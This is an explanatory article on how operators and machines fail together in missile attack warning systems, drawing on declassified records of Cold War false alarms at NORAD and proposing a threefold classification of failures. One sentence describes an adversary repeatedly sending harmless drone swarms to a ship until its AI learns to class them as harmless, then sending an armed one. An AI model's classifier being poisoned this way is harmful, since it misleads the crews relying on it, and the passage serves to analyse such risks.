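# How people and machines fail together in attack warning systems: misunderstood results, too little time and inaccurate output

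## What does a missile warning system do, and what is left to people?

A missile warning system alerts a government to missiles flying towards its territory before they land. It consists of sensors that detect launches, computers that process the data, communication lines that carry it, and crews who judge what it means. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such systems during the Cold War, when a missile could fly from one country to the other in about half an hour. Machine and crew each do part of one task, and the result depends on both. This arrangement is called human-machine teaming. Operators read the machine's output and pass on a judgement. Leaders, who are usually somewhere else, decide what to do about it.

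Strategic Air Command, based in Nebraska, was the Air Force command in charge of the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Before dawn on 3 June 1980, a duty officer there saw that the count of missiles heading for the United States had jumped from 2 to 200 on a display. The same display showed no launches in the readings from the warning satellites and radars. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the duty officers understood from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the sensor readings were blank. Strategic Air Command still sent its bomber crews to start their engines.

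### From the sensor to the screen

Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated that month's alarms, describe how the system detected missiles in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites with infrared sensors monitored for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compared their readings with recorded heat signatures of Soviet missiles. Ground radars then detected the moving missile itself. The PAVE PAWS radars, which faced the oceans, would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after launch, and another radar, PARCS, would detect them only near the end of their flight.

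That order was useful to operators, since an alarm out of sequence was suspect. In June 1978, a computer error at PARCS set off a conference call. Odom (1978), the national security adviser's military assistant, wrote in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had been very unlikely from the start because the radar came late in the sequence. If missiles had been that close, other sensors should have reported them already.

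The system's designers relied on dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics, infrared and radar, should both show an attack before anyone believes it. Something on the ground that resembles a rocket plume in the infrared gives no radar track, and a piece of falling space debris that confuses a radar has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. Hart and Goldwater called the rule a fundamental feature of the system. Waiting for both sensors leaves less time to decide on a response, because radar can confirm a launch only once the missile has risen into view. The rule also guards only against sensor errors. A fault in the computers that receive data from both kinds of sensor can still display missiles that neither has detected.

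Those computers stood inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, at the headquarters of the joint US and Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office for Congress, describes a system with three segments. The communications segment took in messages from all the sensors, converted them and routed them onwards. The second segment turned the warning data into displays and outgoing messages, and also handled aircraft tracks and reports of nuclear explosions. The third kept a catalogue of everything people had put into orbit and predicted when each object would fall. The auditors considered the communications segment the most critical because every message passed through it. It ran on two computers, one processing live data and the other on standby.

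NORAD sent its results from Cheyenne Mountain to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon centre's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all three posts as well as to NORAD, while the other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. An officer in Nebraska or at the Pentagon therefore received information about an attack from submarines both directly from the sensors and from NORAD, but received the northern radars' information about intercontinental missiles only from NORAD.

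Until the summer of 1980, Hart and Goldwater found, NORAD's crew also had no way of seeing what the other posts were receiving. NORAD's own screens received their information by a different route from the messages it sent out, so two officers could look at contradictory screens that were both working as designed, and they would discover the contradiction only by telephone.

### Three levels of conference call

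The formal procedure was a telephone conference call, which the four posts joined whenever the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous. There were three levels of call. Hart and Goldwater gave the counts below for the eighteen months from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | Times held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the command posts | Deciding whether the data showed a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for a possible threat |
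| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Working out the nature of the threat and taking first steps to protect forces | 4 |
| Missile Attack Conference | All senior officials, including the president | Responding to an attack | 0 |

The long first row follows from a choice about which error to risk. A system can report an attack that isn't happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack). A more sensitive sensor misses fewer launches but picks up more of the natural events that look like launches, and someone has to sort these out. Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing problem. In most of the 3,703 routine calls, the crews were dealing with harmless launches, stray heat sources or a sensor that technicians had just repositioned. Nobody reported an attack, so these calls were not strictly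 false alarms.

False alarms can also lead crews to miss a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored. The crews are part of the warning system, so if they dismiss a real attack, the system has missed it even if every satellite detected it.

NORAD's commander ended a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level, by deciding whether the data showed a threat. Strategic Air Command had its own parallel procedure, described in a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, forwarded to the Pentagon. The command's senior controller sounded the alarm that sent the crews of bombers, tankers and command aircraft to start their engines, and its commander in chief then had the engines shut down. Neither step needed a conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction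 from the declassified records, infers that the controller could act at his own discretion.

Hart and Goldwater describe a controller with less discretion than that. They record that until June 1980 the duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack. The officer had only to act on what the screen showed, without judging whether it was right.

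If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It set off protective steps, mainly readying airborne command posts, the aircraft from which commanders could direct their forces if an attack destroyed the posts on the ground. These steps were quick. In March 1980 a Soviet training launch produced a "threat fan", the range of points where a missile might land, that reached as far as Oregon. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference began at 21:32 and lasted five minutes. Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness at 21:30, two minutes before the senior officers were on the line, and the president's airborne command post was rolling by 21:32.

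The president had no part in a call at this level. Under a notification table from the White House (1977), a medium or high assessment from NORAD would immediately turn the call into a Missile Attack Conference. The national security adviser would then join, as would the president if the most senior participant asked.

Officers did not always escalate warnings as the rules described. In October 1979 a radar on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile was about to land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer at the Pentagon should "technically" have brought in the defense secretary and the national security adviser. The officer departed from procedure and held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, and this judgement was correct.

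### Is it real, and what do we do?

The operator judges whether the attack is real, and the leader decides how to respond. That decision depends partly on things sensors can't measure, such as what the other side intends and what retaliation would achieve. The procedures kept the two tasks separate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVORY ITEM* (1977), a set of instructions for rehearsing a Missile Attack Conference, had NORAD's commander present the threat, and that part of the call would end before recommendations began.

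Hart and Goldwater advised against changing this arrangement by giving one commander operational responsibility for both determining whether the country was under attack and responding to it. They argued that each task was hard enough under extreme pressure and that the two called for different considerations. Everyone they asked agreed, but they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally, so the agreement amounts to a shared intuition among officials.

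The senators also concluded more broadly that the country depended on computers but was not controlled by them, since trained people judged the data at every step and only people could order action. This was true of the use of nuclear weapons, because senior civilian and military leaders had to make many more decisions before a bomber with its engines running could be sent to a target. It was less true of the first protective steps, which had already been decided in the standing instruction.

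The operator's answer matters more if the leader plans to launch on warning. Launch on warning is a policy or option of firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected and before it lands. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after explosions on home soil have confirmed it. A country that launches on warning must rely on its warning system alone, because it acts before the absence of explosions could reveal a false alarm.

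The case for launching early was that missile silos, bomber bases and command posts were all vulnerable, so a president who waited might have few forces left to use. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that Strategic Air Command had already adopted launch on warning and trained its missile crews for it by the time President Carter took part in a rehearsal in October 1977. His advisers expected 17 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack and just over five minutes' warning of an attack from submarines. His decision in the rehearsal remains secret. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command cited in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), argued that the option to launch on warning weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

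### What the machines did then and do now

By 1980 machines did most of the work that preceded human judgement. They matched heat signatures, predicted where a missile would land, counted the missiles and sent the totals to distant command posts, where they appeared on displays automatically. People stated NORAD's level of confidence, decided whether to call a conference and gave the orders that followed. The NORAD computers were not considered artificial intelligence, but they were decision-support systems, meaning software that sorts, summarises or recommends and leaves the decision to a person.

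Less public information is available about the present American system. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes it as semi-automated, meaning that technology detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. More automation is in preparation. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. The software is meant to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, was reported to be planning software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and point out connections that analysts might miss.

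A year earlier, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired general, expected AI to enter indirectly, through the intelligence and sensor systems around them. The two American projects concern the warning task itself, so it is already hard to separate the command systems from those around them. Neither project would let a machine make a launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decisions and remain subordinate to human authority.

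## What are the three failures, and how can they be told apart?

Three things can go wrong between the sensor and the operator's judgement. The machine can report something false or fail to report something real (inaccurate output). The operator can misunderstand what the output means or misjudge how far to trust it (misunderstanding). The checks needed to find out what is happening can take longer than the time available (lack of time). Any of these failures can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to dismiss or miss a real attack.

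| Failure | Acting on a false alarm | Dismissing or missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | The display shows missiles that no sensor has detected | The software classes a real launch as a fire, and no alarm sounds |
| Misunderstanding | The sensors correctly detect a test launch, and the operator takes it for an attack | The operator takes a correct report for another fault |
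| Lack of time | The operator has to report before the radar can show an empty sky | The operator is still waiting for confirmation when the missiles land |

An operator who reads every symbol correctly still misunderstands the output if she trusts it more, or less, than the machine's record warrants. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a classification of risks in work that people share with AI, describes some users who approve whatever the machine recommends and others who reject an accurate machine after seeing it fail once. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing evidence against it, is also a form of misunderstanding.

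The word doesn't imply that the operator was careless. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gives examples from aviation in which the interface didn't show the crew what the automatic flight system was doing. Users can get the wrong idea from a machine that works exactly as its designers intended.

### Changing one thing at a time

One way to find out which failure contributed to an incident is to imagine changing one thing, keeping the rest the same, and consider whether the error would still have happened.

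- For inaccurate output, keep the operator and the deadline, and replace the output with a correct one. Would that have prevented the error?
- For misunderstanding, keep the output and the deadline, and replace the operator with someone who knew how the machine produced that output. Would that person have judged rightly?
- For lack of time, keep the output and the operator, and add ten minutes. Would that have been enough?

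Each test needs a limit, because without one the answer is nearly always yes. A "correct output" has to be something a working machine could have reported from its sensor measurements, so it can't include the enemy's intentions. The better-informed operator knows how the machine works but not whether an attack is under way. The extra time has to be short, because anyone who waits long enough can recognize a false alarm when nothing explodes.

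Ten minutes is an arbitrary figure. It seems reasonable for a missile flight of half an hour, but an attack from submarines allows only about five minutes of warning. Ten more minutes would roughly triple that time, so two minutes might be a fairer test.

In an invented incident, a satellite watches a missile field in a hostile country, and the operator must tell the leader by 02:06 whether an attack is under way.

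| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | A gas pipeline catches fire near the missile field. The satellite's software reports several launches and predicts impact at 02:28. |
| 02:02 | The display shows "confidence 97". The operator reads this as a 97 per cent chance of an attack. In fact the software raises the figure each time the satellite looks again and finds the heat still there, as it would with any steady fire. |
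| 02:04 | The display also lists the position of the heat, which hasn't changed since 02:00. A missile would have travelled a long way by now. The operator doesn't look at the position. |
| 02:06 | The operator reports an attack. |
| 02:12 | The radar, which couldn't have detected the missiles any earlier, shows nothing. |

Correct output, a better understanding of the confidence figure, or more time would each have prevented the error. Software that recognised a fire would have raised no alarm. An operator who knew what the confidence figure measured would have distrusted it and looked at the position. Ten more minutes would have moved the deadline to 02:16, four minutes after the radar showed an empty sky.

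Each of the three failures was necessary, given the other two, so none was the real cause on its own. Because one incident can involve several types of failure, counts of incidents by type will probably add up to more than the number of incidents.

Small changes to the story alter the answers. If the radar had been down for repairs until 03:00, ten more minutes would not have helped, and only the output and the operator's understanding would remain as causes. In another version, the launches were real and the software reported them correctly, but the operator had seen a pipeline fire every week that winter and dismissed the report as another. The causes would then be the operator's understanding and the lack of time, because a better-informed operator would have noticed the heat moving, and ten more minutes would have given the operator the radar tracks.

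The answer to all three tests can also be no. Suppose that in the same real attack, the display doesn't show the positions and the radar is out for repair. A better-informed operator would have nothing else to look at, and ten more minutes would bring no new evidence. To prevent the error, someone would have to change two things at once or change something the tests don't cover, such as the decision to run the system without its radar.

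### How one failure leads to another

A wrong output can be harmless if the operator understands it and has time to check it. The Pentagon duty officer's handling of the October 1979 radar report is an example.

As an invented example, suppose a system produces 100 wrong outputs a year. The operator misreads one in ten of them, and in one in ten of those cases the deadline arrives before a check exposes the mistake. That makes one wrong judgement a year. With a shorter deadline, the operator reads more hastily and misreads three in ten, and the check comes too late in three in ten of those cases. There are now nine wrong judgements a year, even though the machine is no less accurate, because the shorter deadline increases both the misreadings and the share of them that are caught too late.

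There is some evidence that misunderstanding is more than a side effect of inaccurate output. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, cites a 2019 result by Bansal and colleagues, who found that teams did better when their human members had an accurate idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

But operators may not understand the evidence they are given. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remote patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. Inaccurate predictions misled them even when explanatory data on the screen didn't support the prediction. The operator in the invented incident was in a similar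 position, with the unchanging coordinates in front of her.

The failures also lead to one another over longer periods. After repeated false alarms, operators expect the next alarm to be false too, so they may misunderstand a real warning. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) points out that a period of strong AI performance can also lead an organisation to drop its independent checks. It also warns that a shared model can mislead many people at once in the same way. Asking a colleague who is looking at the same output is therefore a poor check.

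Inaccurate output can also use up time. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened when the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system failed. The instrument faults that triggered the system also set off many other alarms, and the pilots were already diagnosing those when the system began to act.

### Other ways to classify the failures

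The nearest rival classification comes from the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management Aids*, studied software that would help crews decide what to shoot at. They used four types of failure:

- operational, where a system or a link between systems breaks down, such as a launcher that malfunctions
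- programming, where an error in the AI makes it label a hostile object as harmless, for instance
- human-machine interaction, which includes confusing interfaces, errors of interpretation and lack of trust
- adversarial attack, such as a hacked network or an insider.

These types identify where the fault lies, which an engineer must know to repair it, whereas the three tests identify what would have prevented the error. An operational fault and a programming fault can put the same false missile on the screen, so the operator can't tell them apart.

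The four types also overlap. The school's report lists nine safety concerns for the stage at which sensors detect, track and identify a threat, and it assigns at least two types to each. Mistaking a friendly object for a threat is assigned three. There is also no separate type for timing failures. In the missile defence scenario, a late recommendation from the AI counts as an operational failure, while a person's failure to make a time-sensitive decision counts as human-machine interaction. This is a disadvantage for studying attack warning, because finding out how often timing caused a failure would mean collecting cases from several types.

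An older and more widely used set of terms comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on a machine too much. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they found that false alarms commonly cause this. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will then perform.

Misuse and disuse are kinds of behavior, so they don't exactly match the two directions of misunderstanding, which are mistaken beliefs. The difference matters when time is short. An operator may know that a machine is unreliable and follow it anyway because there is no time to check. Parasuraman and Riley would call this misuse. Under the three tests it counts as lack of time, and more training on the machine's weaknesses wouldn't prevent it.

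*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method for designers to use before anything has gone wrong. Designers draw the machine's steps and the person's steps side by side, mark every point where information passes between them, and examine each point through two "lenses". The first covers whether people use the output as the designer intended, in terms borrowed from Parasuraman and Riley. The second covers the machine's behaviour, divided into accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness.

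These distinctions are much finer than the single category of inaccurate output, and some are useful. A display that turns from green to red when a reading crosses 50 per cent is unstable if the reading hovers around 50. Each colour may be correct when it appears, but an operator watching the display flicker learns very little.

Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One failure they consider is an output that is "not understandable in a timely manner", either because the controller can't make sense of it at all or because working it out takes too long. The three tests would separate these cases, since ten more minutes would help only in the second. Larwood and colleagues say controllers may then start to ignore the recommendations, or accept them without understanding them. They list time-dependency and security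 among the perspectives that still need lenses.

Among studies of nuclear weapons, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, come closest to the threefold division. They group the ways AI could raise nuclear risk into technical challenges, human factors and "leader calculus", and note that a system's poor performance could affect how much people trust AI. But they place shorter decision time under human factors, alongside trust and lack of skill. Their third group covers how leaders judge the military balance, which is not a matter for the operator.

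### Sabotage, organisations and policy

The three tests do not identify who or what caused the wrong output, so a hacked display and a broken one give the same answers. The cause may matter little to an operator with four minutes left, but it matters a great deal to anyone designing safeguards, because an enemy can target a satellite and a radar at the same moment, while accidental faults seldom affect both at once. An enemy can also exploit a system that learns. In one of Cruz and colleagues' scenarios, harmless drone swarms approach a ship repeatedly until its AI has learned to class such swarms as harmless, and then an armed one arrives.

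Organisational causes are missing too. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a Patriot missile defence system failed to intercept the Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the Gulf War. The software's tracking grew less precise the longer the computer ran, which is a case of inaccurate output. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they didn't treat it as a priority because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for so long. Misunderstanding can also have organisational causes. *Machine Failing* argues that when developers hear from operators only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and the interfaces are often confusing as a result.

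Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warns that labels like these can mislead investigators. After an accident, "automation failure" directs them to the technology and "human performance" to the operator's training, but neither leads them to the organisation that knew about the problem. Chiou prefers labels that can overlap, partly because they bring together the people responsible for different parts of a system. The three failures do overlap, but the objection still applies to "misunderstanding", which points to the operator even when the fault lies in the display. If the answer to that test is yes, the investigator should then find out why the operator didn't know.

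Bad policy is the most serious omission from the three failures when they are applied to attack warning. Strategic Air Command's duty officers judged the alarm of 3 June 1980 correctly and didn't need better understanding or more time to do so, but bomber crews still started their engines because a standing instruction required it. The tests would identify only inaccurate output, even though a different instruction would have kept the engines off.

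Policy also determines how much time there is. In the invented incident, the 02:06 deadline for a judgement came from a plan to launch before the predicted impact at 02:28, not from the physics of missiles. A country prepared to ride out an attack could have waited for the radar.

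## How do warning systems come to report attacks that are not happening?

An error can enter a warning system at three points. Something in the outside world can look like a missile to a sensor that is working properly. Data from a test can get into the live system. A faulty component or message can change a correct reading on its way to the screen. The operator sees missiles on the display in every case, but the checks that expose the error differ. Dual phenomenology guards against mistaking other objects for missiles. The operator needs a way to check the sensors that bypasses the affected computer to catch test data and faulty components.

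### The moon over Greenland

In 1957 the US Air Force specified a radar network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), to detect Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic, and asked that it reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. Ray's summary of the requirements in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's own account, doesn't list the moon as a source of false alarms.

The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Each of its search radars sent out two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A climbing missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and the computer could estimate its path from the crossings. On 5 October the rising moon crossed the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time.

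The moon's distance is more than eighty times the radar's intended range. But a radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo, and it keeps sending new pulses, so a very late echo can look like a prompt echo of a more recent pulse. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, gives the delay for the moon's echoes as 2.6 seconds and says they looked the same on the screen as echoes from much nearer missiles.

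Ray writes that NORAD's crew treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impacts. The timing was also odd, since planners expected a Soviet missile's whole flight to last between 33 and 46 minutes, and a missile was unlikely to spend 20 of those minutes climbing from one fan to the next.

Other accounts are more dramatic than Ray's. In Time's version, a "frantic flap" spread over the continent and bombers stood ready on the runways until Holmes, on the telephone at home, worked out what had happened. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9 per cent. Ray includes none of these details. He was writing for the command that ran the radars, which had reason to remember the night as calm. But the missing impact predictions are a specific technical detail, and they explain why nothing followed.

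A spending limit may have contributed to the false alarm involving the moon, though Ray doesn't make this connection. The original plan gave Thule tracking radars, which would follow single objects and so reduce false alarms. The limit delayed them, and the site had none until July 1961.

Engineers then kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, but other things set off the alarm. Receiver maintenance equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference. These false signals appeared in only one of the radar's two fans, so crews could dismiss them easily. Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they crossed both fans, as a missile would. A modification in July 1961 dealt with them at Thule and at the second site in Alaska.

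Sensors can report an attack when they detect something harmless. Hart and Goldwater found that the radar that reported a missile off Oregon in October 1979 had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. Natural phenomena could also cause infrared satellites to give false warnings, as sunlight did with the Soviet ones in 1983.

The Soviet training launch of March 1980 is harder to classify because the missiles were real and the sensors detected them. The General Accounting Office (GAO) still listed the event among the warning system's failures because one missile's threat fan included American territory. GAO also wrongly attributed the March alarm to the radar at Mount Hebo, although its own list correctly gives that radar as the source of the October alarm.

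### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. The tests ran on the computers in Cheyenne Mountain, which the Air Force called the 427M system, and the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to records the National Security Archive published in 2020. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data went out for three minutes.

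NORAD's computers passed warnings on automatically, so Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw the same false attack at the same moment. If one post had telephoned another to check, the answer would have sounded like confirmation, even though all the screens showed data from the same source.

The fullest official account from the time is Defense Secretary Brown's explanation to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the crew at NORAD couldn't immediately recognise the attack as spurious. They had difficulty because the programmers had designed it to look like a real attack.

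NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president or the defense secretary on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the underground Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning of a massive attack.

Within a minute, Brown reported, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon had noticed that the warning did not match data from the real sensors, because they had direct lines to some of them. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The Pentagon's duty director had called a Threat Assessment Conference, and less than six minutes after the first alarm it concluded that there was no attack.

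Accounts of that morning's details conflict:

- **How long it lasted.** The Air Force Historical Foundation and the National Security Archive both give eight minutes, not six. They may be timing something slightly different, since the foundation counts from the first test data to NORAD's formal statement of confidence that there was no attack.
- **How soon people knew.** NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset, the National Security Archive reports. That is difficult to square with ten fighters in the air, unless the fighters took off under a standing rule.
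- **Why the fighters took off.** The State Department told the NATO allies that an earlier alert was the reason. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incident, found that there had been no earlier alert.
- **What the nuclear forces did.** Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear force went to a higher state of alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, has the bomber crews going to their planes.

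Brown is the more reliable source on the bombers. He had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote his top-secret report within two weeks of the event, and the story of crews at their aircraft fits June 1980, when crews did go to their aircraft. His account is also compatible with a preliminary warning to the missile crews, who could have received a message without changing their readiness.

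### Was there a wrong tape?

In the popular version, someone at NORAD put a training tape into the wrong computer. Newspapers printed this within days, based on Pentagon briefings. Robert Gates, then a White House staff member and later defense secretary, repeated it in his memoirs, as did Wright in 2015.

The investigators never established what caused the false warning. They spent four months on tests and analysis, running the last test on 14 February 1980, but couldn't reproduce the failure of the device involved, the Message Generator Recorder. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, sent their report to the Air Force chief of staff that March and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

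A person may have made a mistake, and there may have been a tape, but the evidence doesn't support the popular story that a careless technician picked up the wrong tape. The State Department told the allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape, and that this was not an operator's error. The test software was running on computers connected to the live displays, and nobody knew exactly how its output had reached them. The popular story obscures this by making the alarm look like a lapse that better discipline would prevent.

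NORAD officers told Hart that before the alarm they had asked for a separate computer for testing, and that the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million.

Brown assured Carter in November that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". Nobody was to connect the test computer to the main system without arranging it in advance and warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed as real on two successive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two Pentagon memoranda about what happened.

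On 5 March technicians were running simulations at a new PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast that had not yet entered service. Its computer treated one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data as real data because a switch was in the wrong position. The memoranda, both dated 7 March, differ on whose mistake this was. According to the Joint Chiefs' memorandum, the operator in Australia set the switch wrongly, but according to the one by William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, the operator was following a wrong order from the station at Buckley in Colorado.

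No forces reacted on either day. Before the second test, everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice, and NORAD had switched on warning lights and opened a voice line to the other posts. Brown's remedy therefore helped the crews recognize the test data at once, but it didn't keep the data out.

The November alarm caused more anxiety outside the Pentagon. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet complaint had some merit. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

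### Which night did Brzezinski's phone ring?

The best-known story about the November alarm may be about a different alarm. Gates heard it from Brzezinski, the national security adviser. In his account, Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time and reported that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

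In 2012 the National Security Archive dated these calls to 9 November 1979, but documents it released in 2020 gave reason to doubt that date. In one, Odom wrote about the alarm of 3 June 1980 that he had monitored the conference call "last night" and found it eerie. Hart and Goldwater put the start of that alarm at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, which fits a call at about 3 a.m.

Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) originally dated the call to November, and the Global Issues copy, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), keeps that text. In March 2020, after reading the new documents, Kimball changed the date to 3 June. His corrected version still attributes the false alarm to simulation software, which caused the November alarm, although the June alarm was caused by a faulty chip.

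Other details are just as hard to reconcile. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which suggests November, but the figure of 2,200 suggests June, when the fault was putting twos in place of zeros. The 250 in the first call doesn't fit that pattern, though. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) says officers recognised the June alarms as false within two or three minutes, which leaves little time for three telephone calls. But false missiles returned to the screens on 3 June after the first ones had cleared, so the calls could have been spread over a longer period.

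The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a third night, 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon woke Odom himself over the supposed missile off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Brzezinski could easily have combined several alarms into one by the time he told Gates the story.

The call seems more likely to have happened in June, but the evidence is inconclusive. The confusion has also affected accounts of the November alarm. UPI (2019) places that alarm at 3 a.m., but the time may come from the telephone story and not from any record of the alarm.

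### What the senators counted

The third kind of error comes from what Hart and Goldwater describe as random failures in computers and communications equipment. It can occur without a misleading object or a test. Examples are the computer mistake at the PARCS radar in June 1978 and the chip failure of June 1980. Hart and Goldwater could not say how many such failures there had been, because nobody kept records of them before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year.

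The senators had much better figures for the conference calls.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine Missile Display Conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conferences on a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | 2 | 2 |
| False information from computer faults | no records | no records before June |

The routine calls rose from about four a day to about twelve, and Hart and Goldwater don't explain why. A change in how technicians adjusted the sensors could have produced many of the calls, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the system was getting worse.

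Duty officers also had to assess Soviet missile tests. Brown told Carter that there were 50 to 60 a year and that the officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading in harmless directions. A few lasted long enough, or looked odd enough, for Strategic Air Command to alert crews or start engines. An accurate report of a harmless test could therefore trigger the same initial response as a false report of an attack.

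Officers held the 147 calls about a possible threat to ask whether a detection might be threatening, so even these calls are not a count of false attack reports. They took only four events to the next level: the falling rocket, the Soviet training launch, the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of 3 June 1980. GAO lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, when the chip failed again. GAO is probably wrong, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the alarm stayed below that level.

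Computer errors were thus a tiny share of the events that crews dealt with, but half of those that escalated furthest, and they were the only kind that nobody had been counting. The declassified records contain at least six cases between 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980 in which a computer or ground station passed on false reports of missiles, including a minor one on 28 May. Three of the six involved test data, and the last occurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault of three days earlier. Excluding those four leaves two in seven months, which is close to the spokesmen's estimate. The spokesmen seem to have been thinking only of random faults, not of false reports involving test data.

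### Testing a system while relying on it

NORAD was testing on its live computers because it was still building the system that it used. Hart and Goldwater write that the system came on line in 1979, but in May 1981 GAO's auditors didn't expect it to reach initial operational capability until that November, five years late.

GAO gave two reasons for the delay, the first of which was the computers. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had decided, over NORAD's protests, that NORAD should use the same standard models as other military headquarters. These models were not designed to process data the moment it arrived, as missile warning requires. NORAD's programmers had to write extra software to compensate, which cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of the software budget. NORAD also put off 49 requirements of the missile warning system because the computers lacked the capacity.

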